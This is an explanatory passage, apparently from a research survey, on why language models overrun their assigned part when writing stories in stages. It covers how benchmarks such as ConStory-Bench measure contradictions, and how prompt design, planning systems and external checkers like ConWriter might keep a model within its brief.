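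A character can also forget what she knows. In part 4, Mara might unfold the letter and collapse in shock, although she read it two parts earlier. This could happen if the prompt replaces the text of part 2 with a summary that leaves out the letter. Wan and Chen's system might also allow this mistake, because its list of past events excludes anything already in the outline. The outline includes Mara reading the letter, but in part 4, so the model might leave the early reading off the list. The system also records what each character knows, which could still prevent the mistake.

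Finally, the model may leave out the lock-picking because the drawer is already open. Parts 2 and 3 are then consistent, but a later part may depend on the missing event. If the outline had a fifth part in which the brother finds scratches around the lock, nothing in the story would explain them.

### How ConStory-Bench finds contradictions

The most detailed evidence on contradictions in models' stories comes from ConStory-Bench, a benchmark that Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in Stories*. They took material from seven public collections and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn it into 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. There are four tasks:

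- **Generation** (751 prompts): write a story from a minimal setup.
- **Continuation** (432): finish a story that has already begun.
- **Expansion** (422): develop a short but fairly complete plot.
- **Completion** (395): fill in the plot between a given beginning and ending.

The benchmark divides errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates, conflicting durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, broken causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
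| Characterization | Memory contradictions, knowledge contradictions, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| World-building | Broken world rules, broken social norms, geographical contradictions |
| Factual detail | Changed appearances, confused names, mismatched numbers |
| Narrative and style | Confused point of view, inconsistent tone, shifts in style |

The checker uses o4-mini as its judge and works in four stages:

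1. It reads the story once for each category and picks out passages that might conflict.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it quotes the evidence, explains the conflict and names the subtype.
4. It saves the results in a standard format, with the position of every quotation.

The main score is the consistency error density (CED):

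CED of one story = errors / (words / 10,000)

An 8,000-word story with two errors scores 2 / 0.8 = 2.5. If a model's only other story has 10,000 words and no errors, the model's score is the average of 2.5 and 0, or 1.25. Averaging gives short stories a lot of influence, since a single error in an 800-word story scores 12.5. The paper's formula averages the stories' scores, but its worked example divides the total errors by the total words. For the five stories in that example, the two methods give 1.43 and 1.83.

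Wan and Chen also point out that the benchmark's released code counts the subtypes with at least one error, rather than the total number of contradictions. If Mara is shocked to learn about her father in three separate scenes, the code counts one error. An overrun may cause several similar contradictions, so the score could understate the damage.

### Which errors could come from an overrun?

Four of the subtypes fit Mara's story:

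| Subtype | Example |
|---|---|
| Memory contradiction | Mara reads the letter in part 2, but the same news shocks her in part 4. |
| Knowledge contradiction | Part 2 skips ahead and has Mara talk about the letter, although she has never opened the drawer. |
| Effect without a cause | Her brother finds scratches on a lock that nobody has picked. |
| Abandoned plot element | Mara borrows lock picks in part 1, but the drawer opens early and she never uses them. |

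None of the 19 subtypes clearly covers an event that happens twice. The judge might report the second opening of the drawer as broken causal logic, or miss it. All four subtypes in the table can also have causes other than an overrun. For example, a model could have Mara read the letter where the outline puts it and still write, ten chapters later, as if she had never read it.

The benchmark's most common errors fall into two categories, factual detail and timeline/plot. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error density was 0.224 for factual detail and 0.128 for timeline/plot, but only 0.017 for characterization, which includes contradictions in memory and knowledge. Errors in which a character forgets a revelation are therefore probably a small part of the total, at least when a model writes the whole story from one prompt. The timeline/plot category is harder to interpret because it includes missing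 causes and abandoned plots as well as wrong dates.

### Results for different models

These are some of the results from *Lost in Stories*, for models released in 2024 and 2025:

| Model | CED | Errors per story | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 0.09 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.37 | 8,929 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 0.18 | 4,949 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 0.15 | 3,724 |
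| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 0.19 | 2,765 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.09 | 1,241 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | 1.300 | 0.34 | 3,227 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were about seven times as long.

*MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 38 of the prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. When the models wrote directly from the prompt, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.520, Claude Opus 4.7 0.199, GPT-5.4 0.193 and GPT-5.5 0.067. If GPT-5.5's stories averaged 9,000 words, its score amounts to only about two errors across all 38 stories, so small differences between these models mean little.

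The same researchers ran four existing systems that divide the writing into stages. With the same models, these systems scored between 0.84 and 13.41, all worse than the model writing alone. Overruns could contribute to this, because each stage may start from a plan that the previous text has already departed from. But the stages may also fail to pass on ordinary details such as eye color, and the researchers didn't record what caused the errors. Writing in parts doesn't always increase contradictions. Wan and Chen's chapter-by-chapter system produced fewer than direct writing did.

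As with NCP-Bench, the scores depend on the judge. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, Wan and Chen measured a CED of 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna writing directly, or 8.0 when they counted every contradiction. Even the lower figure is about 80 times GPT-5.5's score in the other study, evidently because the judges differ far more than the models do.

### How often is the judge right?

To test their checker, Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were planted. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found fewer than a fifth of the planted errors.

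The checker may be less precise on ordinary stories, which contain far fewer errors than the five per story in this test. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people checked the automatic judge's results for 36 stories written for ConStory-Bench prompts. Four of the eight errors the judge reported were real, and it missed one. This is weak evidence because the counts are so small, but false alarms could make up much of a low CED.

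### Length, position and uncertainty

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors in a story rose roughly linearly with its length, though the correlation was much stronger for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.973) than for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.478).

The density of errors doesn't necessarily rise with story length. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of at least 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. Grok 4 Fast's density fell from 1.39 to 0.48 and then 0.41, while Qwen3.5-Plus's rose from 0.17 to 0.41 and then fell to 0.33. With only 20 stories per length, much of this variation could be chance. Judges also miss more errors in very long stories, so Wan and Chen score only about the last 10,000 words.

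If overruns cause many of the errors, stories with more parts should have more errors, even at the same length. A 10,000-word story in 20 parts has 19 places where one part could run into the next, while the same story in five parts has four. ConStory-Bench can't test this because its prompts don't divide the story into parts.

The benchmark also records where the conflicting passages appear. For six of the seven reported subtypes, the original fact came on average 20–24% of the way through the story, and the contradiction came at 34–49%. According to the paper, contradictions cluster between 40% and 60%, but most of the contradiction averages are below that range.

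The two conflicting passages in a memory contradiction were on average 25% of the story apart, which would be ten chapters in a novel of forty equal chapters. If a chapter contradicted an overrun in the previous one, the gap would be much shorter, so many of the memory contradictions in the benchmark probably have another cause, such as the model losing track of an old detail.

Contradictions also tend to appear where the model is less certain what to write next. Li and colleagues measured this with entropy:

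entropy = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Here each *p* is the probability of a possible next token. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. In stories by Qwen3-30B-A3B, entropy averaged 1.28 in passages with errors, 12% higher than the average of 1.14 over the whole text. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, it was 19% higher.

The researchers suggest using high entropy as a warning sign. But entropy may be high partly because of the kind of detail the model is writing. A model has many options when it chooses a name, a date or an eye color, and these details are also easy to contradict. A fairer comparison would be between errors and correct passages about the same kinds of details. The study also doesn't show whether entropy rises when a brief conflicts with the text before it, as the brief does in part 3 of Mara's story.

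### Contradictions from missing events

The best evidence on dropped events comes from summaries and retellings. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) defines a continuity error as a statement that the rest of the story implies is false. The contradiction can be implicit, because readers also use common sense.

The researchers asked models from 2024 to summarize 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each. A detector based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged at least one continuity error in 31% of the original stories and in at least 45% of the summaries, with GPT-4o having the lowest rate among the models.

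The models often left out an event that a later one depended on. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and then he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so its dragon goes straight from sleeping to chasing the prince. Mara's story would have the same kind of gap if it skipped the lock-picking and her brother then found scratches on the lock.

The increase was larger when models moved 207 short tales to the present day. The detector flagged errors in 14% of the originals, 27% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's versions and 53% of GPT-4o-mini's. The models often introduced errors by keeping details that no longer made sense, such as a talking horse that surprises nobody in a modern town.

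The detector was correct about 74% of the time on a balanced test of short stories, about as often as the human readers. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, it was correct only 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The original fairy tales were probably longer than their summaries, so its results for the two may not be equally reliable. The models also omitted events to save space, whereas a model that had overrun its part would omit an event because it no longer fits the story. The study therefore shows the effect a missing event can have, but it doesn't measure how often overruns cause events to go missing.

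### When an overrun contradicts nothing

A model can also recover from an overrun by abandoning the plan. If it has the full text of the failed part 2, it might write a part 3 in which Mara confronts her brother about his lies, and a part 4 in which they set off to find their father. The story could then have a CED of zero even though it no longer follows its outline. A story can also follow every brief and still give the brother blue eyes in one part and brown eyes in another.

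None of these studies recorded both overruns and contradictions, so they can't show what share of continuity errors comes from overruns. Even a strong correlation between the two wouldn't establish that share, because a weaker model might produce more of both.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Sclar and colleagues created test stories by joining the first act of a tale to later acts from a version with one fact changed. Researchers could use a similar method to plant overruns:

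1. Write a part 2 for each of several hundred outlines, and have people confirm that it stops in the right place.
2. Make two longer versions of each. One continues into the events of part 3, and the other adds the same number of words about harmless new events, such as a phone call.
3. Have the same model write the remaining parts several times for each version, using the original briefs.
4. Count the contradictions between part 2 and the later parts without knowing which version came first. Record repeated and missing events as well.

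Both longer versions add the same amount of text for the model to contradict, so if the stories with overruns contain more errors, the extra text alone can't explain the difference.

The researchers would also need to know how often the model overruns without their help. They could then estimate the share of errors that overruns cause:

share = frequency of overruns × extra errors per overrun / average errors per story

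As an invented example, suppose 20% of stories overrun, and an overrun raises the average number of errors per story from 0.3 to 0.8. The average across all stories is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4 errors, and overruns cause 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 25% of them.

The experiment would also benefit from varying what the model sees when it writes part 3, by giving it only the new brief, a summary of part 2, or the full text. With the full text, the model might repeat fewer events but drop more. The experiment would then have to continue to the end of the story, because a missing event may not cause a contradiction until a much later part depends on it.

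## Which prompts and outlines keep a model within its part?

Keeping Mara out of the drawer in part 2 is easier than repairing parts 3 and 4 afterwards. In the current one-sentence brief, she finds a locked drawer and asks her brother about it, and he refuses to answer. A writer can make five changes to the prompt, each aimed at a different cause of overruns. No published experiment appears to have measured how much any of them helps, so the support for them comes from practitioners' advice and studies of related problems.

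### Five changes to the brief

The simplest change is to ask for one beat per call (a single request to the model). The model then has fewer instructions to follow and no next beat to move on to. The drawback is that the writer has to join the passages. A scene written in five calls has five openings and five endings, and the model may end each passage with a reflective line. Novelcrafter's *Scene Beat* suggests generating a whole scene at once if the writer has a clear idea of it and doesn't want to spend time joining passages, but warns that good results are much harder to get this way.

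A prompt can describe the final situation instead of prohibiting an event. "The drawer is still locked" excludes the same event as "Do not open the drawer", but it also gives the model something to write towards. "Mara doesn't know that her father is alive" puts the secret in the prompt, which "Mara doesn't know what is in the drawer" avoids. The fact ledgers that Ma and colleagues gave their narrator models could include the riskier wording, such as "the player is not yet aware of X". The *Toy Story* narrator revealed Buzz Lightyear with a similar denial. A smaller drawback of describing the final situation is that the model may copy the description into the last line.

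A stop instruction is meant to make the model end the text after the refusal, even though the story could easily continue. Novelcrafter's *Crafting Beats* suggests "[end here]" as a quick fix. This can't prevent the model from having the brother hand over the key halfway through, and it may make the passage end abruptly.

The length should suit the number of events:

word target = number of events × words per event

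At 100 to 150 words per event, the three events in part 2 need 300 to 450 words. Novelcrafter's general-purpose prompt defaults to 400, which would fit. For models that write too much, the company suggests lowering the word or token output. A lower word target leaves less room for extra events, but a token limit only cuts the text off, possibly after Mara has opened the drawer.

When writers want long scenes, models may write too little. Novelcrafter says that models count badly and may need a target much higher than the length the writer wants. A model that reaches the higher target could fill the extra length with events from the next part. Wan and Chen's word-count check avoids inflated targets by telling the model how long a rejected draft was before the rewrite. But if a draft of part 2 is 600 words short, the model might add the letter to make up the difference.

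Finally, the writer has to decide whether to withhold later events, which risks contradictions, or list them as reserved, which risks revealing them.

### The rewritten prompt for part 2

This version withholds the later events:

> Write the next passage of a novel, in the past tense and from Mara's point of view.
>
> Situation at the start: Mara is staying with her brother in the house where they grew up. She is alone in the study, and he is washing up in the kitchen.
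>
> Events, in this order:
>
> 1. Mara finds a locked drawer in the desk.
> 2. She goes to the kitchen and asks her brother about it.
> 3. He refuses to answer.
>
> Situation at the end: The drawer is still locked. Mara doesn't know what is in it. Her brother is keeping his reasons to himself, and the two of them are at odds.
>
> Invent gestures, small talk and objects in the rooms. Leave the contents of the drawer and the brother's reasons open.
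>
> Length: about 400 words, most of them on the conversation.
>
> Finish with the brother's refusal or Mara's first reaction to it. [end here]

The line about leaving the contents open is meant to keep the model from inventing details that contradict the story, such as a drawer full of their mother's medical records. The line about gestures and small talk gives the model harmless material to fill the space. Because instructions compete with one another, a writer who adds more about style should probably remove something else.

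To list the later events as reserved, the writer could add this paragraph before the events:

> Reserved for later parts: Mara picks the lock. She reads a letter in the drawer, which shows that their father is alive. Use this only to avoid contradictions.

The model can now avoid the medical records without being vague, make the brother's refusal fit his real reason, and have him mention Dad in the present tense. A compromise is to give the model only the detail that the passage must not contradict, such as "The drawer contains a single sheet of paper."

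### Novelcrafter's advice on vague beats

Novelcrafter treats the stop instruction as a workaround. According to *Crafting Beats*, models often write past a beat because the beat isn't specific enough, so they invent new locations and write toward a natural conclusion. The guide recommends that every beat name the characters and their actions, outline what they discuss, and mention any change of location. It also recommends using names instead of pronouns, because models mix characters up.

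*Scene Beat* gives a good example of a character keeping a secret. Delilah, a mechanic, is repairing a sabotaged power system when she finds an earring she recognizes. An investigator questions her, and she answers but doesn't show him the earring. The beat ends as she leaves, worried that he knows she is hiding something. Keeping the secret is an event in the beat, so the model can write a scene about it, and her worry lets the passage end with the question still open. Mara's brother could also show that he is hiding something, by drying one plate for much too long.

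Neither guide reports a controlled test or identifies the models its advice is based on. The advice fits the idea that models invent events to fill gaps in a brief, but it could also reflect the habits of older models.

### Should the model see the later outline?

There appears to be no published test, from 2026 or earlier, that gives a model the same briefs with and without the later outline and counts the overruns. The closest evidence is the secret-word experiment by Holtzman and West, which also included stories written with no instruction to hide the word. The table shows how often the reader model picked the right story (chance is 50%):

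| Writer | Word in the prompt, no secrecy | "Do not mention" or hint at it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100% | 70–79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% |

The secrecy instruction helped four of the five models, but only GPT-5.4's stories stopped pointing the reader to the right word. A "reserved" label may similarly reduce early disclosure in most models without stopping it. Withholding the word would prevent the leak completely, because a model can't hint at a word it hasn't seen.

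Holtzman and West also told the models to focus on a different word. For Llama, matches with the real secret fell to 51%, while the replacement word leaked 71% of the time. Leakage of the secret fell by 16 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek and Opus, but this didn't work for Sonnet. This is some reason to pair a reserved list with plenty of concrete material for the current part, although an event from the story's own outline may be harder to displace than an unrelated word.

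Researchers could test this directly with little effort. They could take a few hundred outlines and have each model write part 2 with the later events withheld, shown without comment, or listed as reserved. They would then count later events, early disclosures, and details that contradict parts 3 and 4. Withholding the later events should produce the most contradictions.

### Writing towards a known event

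Early outline generators showed a model where the plot was going by giving it the text that came after the part it had to write. Yang and colleagues built DOC's outliner on a version of GPT-3 that took the text before a gap as a prompt and the text after it as a suffix, then wrote the middle. To break part 2 of Mara's story into smaller events, the program would put the premise, the characters and the heading for part 2 in the prompt, and parts 3 and 4 in the suffix. The model could then lead up to the lock-picking, whose position in the suffix made clear that it came later.

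Zhu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Story Plot Generator*, describe making the join smoother by relabeling the outline. When the model was about to write item 1a, the program changed point 2 to item 1b, point 3 to 1c and so on, so the model's input was a single list with its first item missing.

Llama-2-13B-chat doesn't accept a suffix, so Zhu and colleagues put the later outline points in an ordinary prompt. When the model was supposed to expand point 1, its output was nearly identical to those later points unless the prompt included instructions against repeating them. This is an overrun in an outline instead of in prose. The paper doesn't say how often it happened, and the model dates from 2023 and is small by today's standards.

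They made three changes to the prompt:

- The later points came first and the current task last, because the model tended to continue from the end of the prompt.
- An instruction at the top told the model to use the suffix only as "complementary information".
- The task itself told the model to write one or two points without repeating the suffix, and then stop.

The order is easy to copy. Wan and Chen use a similar one in their prompts, putting the full outline near the start and the current chapter at the end. Neither paper tests the order separately.

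### Making the outline more even

If an outline mixes large and small events, a word target that suits one brief may be wrong for the next. "Mara learns the truth about her family" could fill three chapters, while "Mara finds a locked drawer" takes only a paragraph. In *Improving Pacing in Long-Form Story Planning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to even out the size of events with CONCOCT, a system that repeatedly expands the vaguest item in an outline.

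The researchers first trained a small model to judge which of two descriptions is more concrete. For the training data, they had ChatGPT summarize books from Project Gutenberg, both by chapter and by paragraph. A chapter summary condenses the text about 40 to 1 and a paragraph summary barely at all, so the researchers labeled the chapter summaries as vaguer. They paired summaries on similar topics and cut them to similar lengths so that the model couldn't rely on length.

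CONCOCT then compares each outline item with all the others:

concreteness of an item = average probability that it is more concrete than each other item

It splits the item with the lowest score into smaller events. If a new event isn't sufficiently more concrete than the item it came from, ChatGPT has to write another. Mara's family secret would soon be split into a letter, a phone call and a train journey, while the drawer would stay unchanged.

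The baseline used the same prompts but expanded every item to the same depth. People compared the two systems' outlines for 100 premises at each of two lengths, and then compared 126 story excerpts:

| More consistent pacing | CONCOCT | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Short outlines | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Long outlines | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| Story excerpts | 57.2% | 42.8% |

The gain is modest, and it shrinks once ChatGPT turns the outlines into prose. The concreteness judge was right 90% of the time on book summaries, but only 55% of the time when it had to pick out outline items that people had marked as too vague, where guessing would give 50%.

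Wang and colleagues measured pacing but didn't count overruns. Uniform pacing should make it easier to set one length for every brief, but they point out that writers don't always want it. An author may well spend a chapter on the letter and a sentence on the train journey.

### Fixing the end of each chapter first

*STORYTELLER* (2025) describes a planning system that decides how a chapter ends before it fills in the middle. The system works from chapter summaries and breaks each chapter into nodes, which are short statements with a subject, a verb and an object. For part 2 of Mara's story, it might work like this:

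1. It writes a begin node, "Mara finds drawer", and an end node, "brother refuses Mara", after checking the chapters before and after.
2. It proposes a plot node to go between them, such as "Mara questions brother".
3. It looks up recent events involving Mara or her brother, and a model accepts or rewrites the proposed node.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a new node matches the end node.
5. It writes the chapter from the finished list.

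The end node serves the same purpose as the final situation in the rewritten Mara prompt. It keeps the plan for one chapter from extending into the next, but the model could still add the letter when it writes the prose.

*STORYTELLER* used GPT-4o to write stories from 200 prompts. Human readers preferred its stories to those of an updated version of DOC 82% of the time, and to stories GPT-4o wrote directly 91% of the time. The direct stories averaged 1,076 words and *STORYTELLER*'s averaged 7,594, so length may explain much of the second result. The updated DOC's stories averaged 7,323 words, so that comparison is fairer.

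Two ablations each removed one component of the system. The overall score, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 89.4 to 79.1 without the review of proposed nodes, and to 87.7 without the record of characters and their relationships. The study didn't test the system without end nodes or check whether chapters stopped where they should, so the preference for its stories is little evidence of whether end nodes prevent overruns.

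### Planning what each beat withholds

The researchers behind *Spoiler Alert* also built a writing system to make endings harder to guess. It has three steps:

1. A model breaks a well-known story into seven beats. For each, it notes the action, the narrative technique and what makes the beat memorable. Sometimes it gets the full text of a *New Yorker* story, and sometimes only a title, such as "The Lottery", which it has to recall from training.
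2. The model adapts this template to a new story idea. According to the paper, the resulting plan states what each beat reveals or withholds, how it creates tension and how the stakes rise.
3. The model writes the whole story, with an instruction to follow the beats closely.

For Mara, the plan might state that part 2 reveals the brother's fear but withholds its cause. This is more useful than a bare list of events because it gives the model a reason to leave the refusal unexplained. The prompt printed for step 2 calls only for a "to-do list" of structural beats, so what to withhold has to come from the template or the model's own judgment.

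On the 100-Endings metric, the share of wrong guesses in the last fifth of the story rose for all three models. *New Yorker* stories score 0.607:

| Model | Writing directly | With the system | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.137 | 0.340 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.443 | 41% |

The paper's claim that the gap closes by "roughly half" is based on Sonnet, the best case. Averaged over the whole story, Sonnet's score rose from 0.606 to 0.749, close to the magazine's 0.765. GPT-5.2's gain was too small to rule out chance.

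The human check raises some doubt about these gains. Three of its six stories came from the system, and readers rated one of them the tensest of the six (4.8 out of 5) and another the least tense (1.4). The system's stories scored as slightly harder to predict than the others when the judge model assessed the sampled endings (0.69 against 0.67), but easier when people did (0.58 against 0.67). The researchers caution that the sample is too small to be conclusive, but it remains unclear whether people would notice the improvement.

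It is also unclear which step helps, because the researchers have so far compared only the full system with direct writing. The template, the level of detail and the decisions about what to withhold could each be responsible. The researchers plan to remove the steps one at a time.

An ablation of *MUSE*, the writing system from September 2026, suggests that detailed planning improves writing quality. Removing the outline design, which includes a tree of beats, lowered the system's two quality scores by 2.25 and 6.42 points on average across four models. The complete system had scored 3.58 and 8.00 points higher than direct writing. The scores don't count overruns.

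In the *Spoiler Alert* system, the model sees the ending throughout, yet its endings are harder to guess than those it writes without a plan. Showing a model later events therefore doesn't always spoil the story. But this model writes all seven beats in one go, so it can put each event where it belongs. A model that writes only part 2 but sees the letter from a later part can only include it too early.

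### Do tight briefs make the prose worse?

A model with such narrow instructions might write stiff prose, or pad three small events to fill the page. Padding happens mainly when the requested length is too long for the events, so the writer can ask for fewer words or put more into the scene, for example by having Mara try two excuses before she asks directly.

Detailed beats can also lead the model to write too little. Novelcrafter lists "Not many words were written" as a common complaint about them, and advises writers to mark where they want the model to elaborate. Mara's prompt does this with its instruction to spend most of the words on the conversation.

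The studies of detailed planning found little sign that it made the writing worse. People found CONCOCT's stories about as interesting as the baseline's. The *Spoiler Alert* system changed EQ-Bench scores by +3.0 points for Sonnet, −1.1 for Opus and −2.6 for GPT-5.2, all of which could be due to chance. But the EQ-Bench judge rates models' stories above the *New Yorker*'s, so its scores may not reflect stiffness. None of these studies tested telling a model to stop at a fixed point, which is the restriction most likely to make a passage feel cut short.

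*Planning Beyond Text* (2026) raises a different objection, that a rigid outline makes it hard to revise a plot without rewriting much of the earlier text. This is a good reason not to freeze the whole outline, as Wan and Chen's system does. A writer can hold the model to part 2 and change the brief for part 3 afterwards. If the model mentions in part 2 that the drawer's handle has no dust on it, part 3 can begin with Mara wondering who has been opening the drawer.

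## Can a program outside the model decide which events may happen yet?

A model can write that Mara opens the drawer even when the brief clearly says it stays locked. A program that runs between parts of the story can partly control which events happen by keeping the story state in its own records, choosing which planned events go into the next prompt, and checking each draft before the story continues.

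Three systems from 2026 do some of this, but none of their evaluations counted overruns. Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Generation tested whether models recognize when a planned event is due, and the evaluations of ConWriter and NSTAgent counted contradictions.

### Holding an event back until its trigger occurs

*Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks foreshadowing in a story. It stores each instance as a setup, a payoff that resolves it, and a trigger that has to happen in between. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the setup is the disappearance of Sir Henry's boot from his hotel room. The trigger comes when the investigation reveals the hound and the villain's need for something that carries a scent. The payoff is that the villain stole the boot to train the hound to hunt Sir Henry, which makes sense only after the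 trigger.

For each new scene, the program goes through three steps:

1. It compares every stored trigger with the story so far and selects the payoffs whose trigger has occurred.
2. It adds those payoffs to the prompt as events the scene must include, and the model writes the scene.
3. It removes the payoffs that the scene delivered, and stores any new setups along with their triggers and payoffs.

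A writer could store the rest of Mara's story like this:

| Setup | Trigger | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mara finds a locked drawer | Her brother refuses to answer | She picks the lock |
| Her brother is hiding something | The drawer is open | She reads that their father is alive |

When the program prepares part 2, neither trigger has occurred, so it leaves both the lock-picking and the letter out of the prompt. After the brother refuses in part 2, the program adds the lock-picking to the prompt for part 3. Once the drawer is open in part 3, it adds the letter to the prompt for part 4. This has the same effect as a writer withholding later events by hand, except that the program decides when to add them.

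This keeps the planned letter out of part 2, but it can't stop the model from inventing something similar. The brother might hand over the key, and Mara might open the drawer and find their mother's medical records. The program would then detect that the drawer is open and release the letter for part 3, one part early, so one overrun can cause another. The lock-picking would stay on the list, because the refusal that should release it never happened. A safer trigger would also name the part, such as "part 3 has ended and the drawer is open".

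### Can models tell when a payoff is due?

The system also depends on how well it recognizes a trigger. The paper calls the selection deterministic, but in the main experiment a language model reads the prose and judges whether the trigger has occurred.

Yun and colleagues used 629 pairs of setups and payoffs from human-written summaries of 148 books. In the first experiment, they cut each summary off just before the payoff and had a model write the next sentence. A judge gave 1 point if the sentence agreed with the real payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff. The system raised the average from 0.57 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.66 to 0.94 for Claude Haiku 4.5. This experiment mainly tests coverage, because the researchers had chosen the right moment and the program supplied the payoff, so the model only had to write what the prompt required.

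The second experiment is about timing. A model read each summary one sentence at a time and decided after every sentence whether the payoff was due. It couldn't take back a decision. The table compares the full system with a prompt that listed the unresolved setups but enforced no triggers:

| Model | Too early, list only | Too early, with triggers | Late, list only | Late, with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
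| GPT-4.1-mini | 235 | 166 | 17 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 451 | 439 | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 522 | 490 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 601 | 550 | 0 | 5 |

Triggers helped GPT-4.1-mini considerably, but it still judged 26% of the payoffs to be due before they were. The small models improved little. None of these models is current.

In the appendix, a decision counts as correct if it comes within three sentences of the real payoff. The early and late counts evidently leave out decisions within that margin, because the three counts never add up to more than 629. The margin is generous for a summary, where three sentences can cover a whole chapter, so a decision counted as correct could still release Mara's letter one part too soon.

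With triggers, GPT-4.1-mini made fifteen times as many early errors as late ones. That looks like the haste behind overruns, but the test itself makes early errors more likely. The median payoff comes 13 sentences after its setup, which leaves about ten sentences where a "yes" would be too early. If the model had a 3% chance of a mistaken "yes" at each of them, the chance of at least one would be:

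1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%

A small error rate per sentence is therefore enough to explain the result.

The most common mistake was to treat an intention or a preparation as the event itself, like counting the drawer as opened when Mara has only taken out a lock pick. This matters for any program that has to decide what has already happened. But the experiment only shows how well a model recognizes when a payoff is due in an existing story, not whether a model writing a new story narrates only the events the program has released.

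### Checking a scene against required and forbidden changes

In *ConWriter*, Li and colleagues describe a system that checks each scene after the model has drafted it. Before the draft, it draws up a list of preconditions, a list of required changes and a list of forbidden changes. For part 2 of Mara's story, the lists might be:

| Preconditions | Required changes | Forbidden changes |
|---|---|---|
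| The drawer is locked | Mara finds the drawer | The drawer is opened |
| Mara doesn't know about the drawer | She asks her brother about it | Mara learns that their father is alive |
| | He refuses to answer | |

The program then adds up the violations. In the failed draft, the brother hands over the key, and Mara opens the drawer and reads the letter:

violations = broken preconditions + missing changes + forbidden changes + other contradictions = 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 3

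The missing change is the refusal, so the same check can catch both a gap in coverage and an overrun.

If the score is above zero, the program gives the model a list of the rules the draft broke and what it must preserve. The model rewrites the affected sentences, and the program checks the scene again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The program also estimates the model's uncertainty about each sentence and checks uncertain scenes more thoroughly. Only a scene that passes becomes part of the story and updates the story state. The program leaves out any scene that never passes, so the story could lack an event that later parts depend on.

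This design is of limited use against overruns, partly because its forbidden list is meant for invalid or contradictory changes. Opening a drawer in part 2 contradicts nothing that has happened so far, so the list would not block it unless somebody added the events of later briefs.

Second, the system turns its lists into instructions for the writing model. The prompt would then include the instruction that Mara must not learn that their father is alive, which carries the usual risk of giving the secret away. The program could avoid this by keeping the sensitive items out of the prompt and using them only in the check.

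Third, the system repairs individual sentences. If Mara picks the lock after the refusal, deleting the last few sentences may be enough. But in the failed draft, everything after the key depends on the brother giving in, so a repair would have to replace half the scene.

### Fewer contradictions or longer stories?

Li and colleagues tested ConWriter on the first five prompts from each of ConStory-Bench's four tasks, or 20 stories for each model and length. They set a minimum length but no maximum. The table gives the consistency error density (CED, errors per 10,000 words) and the average length:

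| Model | Minimum words | CED, direct | CED, ConWriter | Words, direct | Words, ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3,000 | 0.166 | 0.035 | 3,190 | 4,861 |
| | 6,000 | 0.411 | 0.073 | 6,721 | 7,412 |
| | 12,000 | 0.330 | 0.163 | 12,141 | 16,483 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3,000 | 1.066 | 0.134 | 4,517 | 3,643 |
| | 6,000 | 0.642 | 0.297 | 8,274 | 6,820 |
| | 12,000 | 0.660 | 0.326 | 12,106 | 12,564 |
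| GPT-5.4-nano | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,146 | 5,751 |
| | 6,000 | 0.253 | 0.055 | 6,398 | 8,928 |
| | 12,000 | 0.079 | 0.032 | 12,492 | 16,516 |

ConWriter's stories often ran far past the target, which lowers the density even if the number of errors stays the same. The first row is an extreme case. Qwen3.5-Plus's CED fell by 79%, but the average lengths and the minimum of 3,000 words leave room for only one error in each set of 20 stories. The length of the story with the error follows from the score:

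direct: 10,000 / (20 × 0.1657) ≈ 3,000 words

ConWriter: 10,000 / (20 × 0.0352) ≈ 14,200 words

The whole improvement comes from the error appearing in a much longer story.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are better evidence. At 3,000 words, its scores correspond to roughly ten errors with direct writing and one with ConWriter, although ConWriter's stories were shorter. At 12,000 words, the number fell from about sixteen to eight in stories of similar length.

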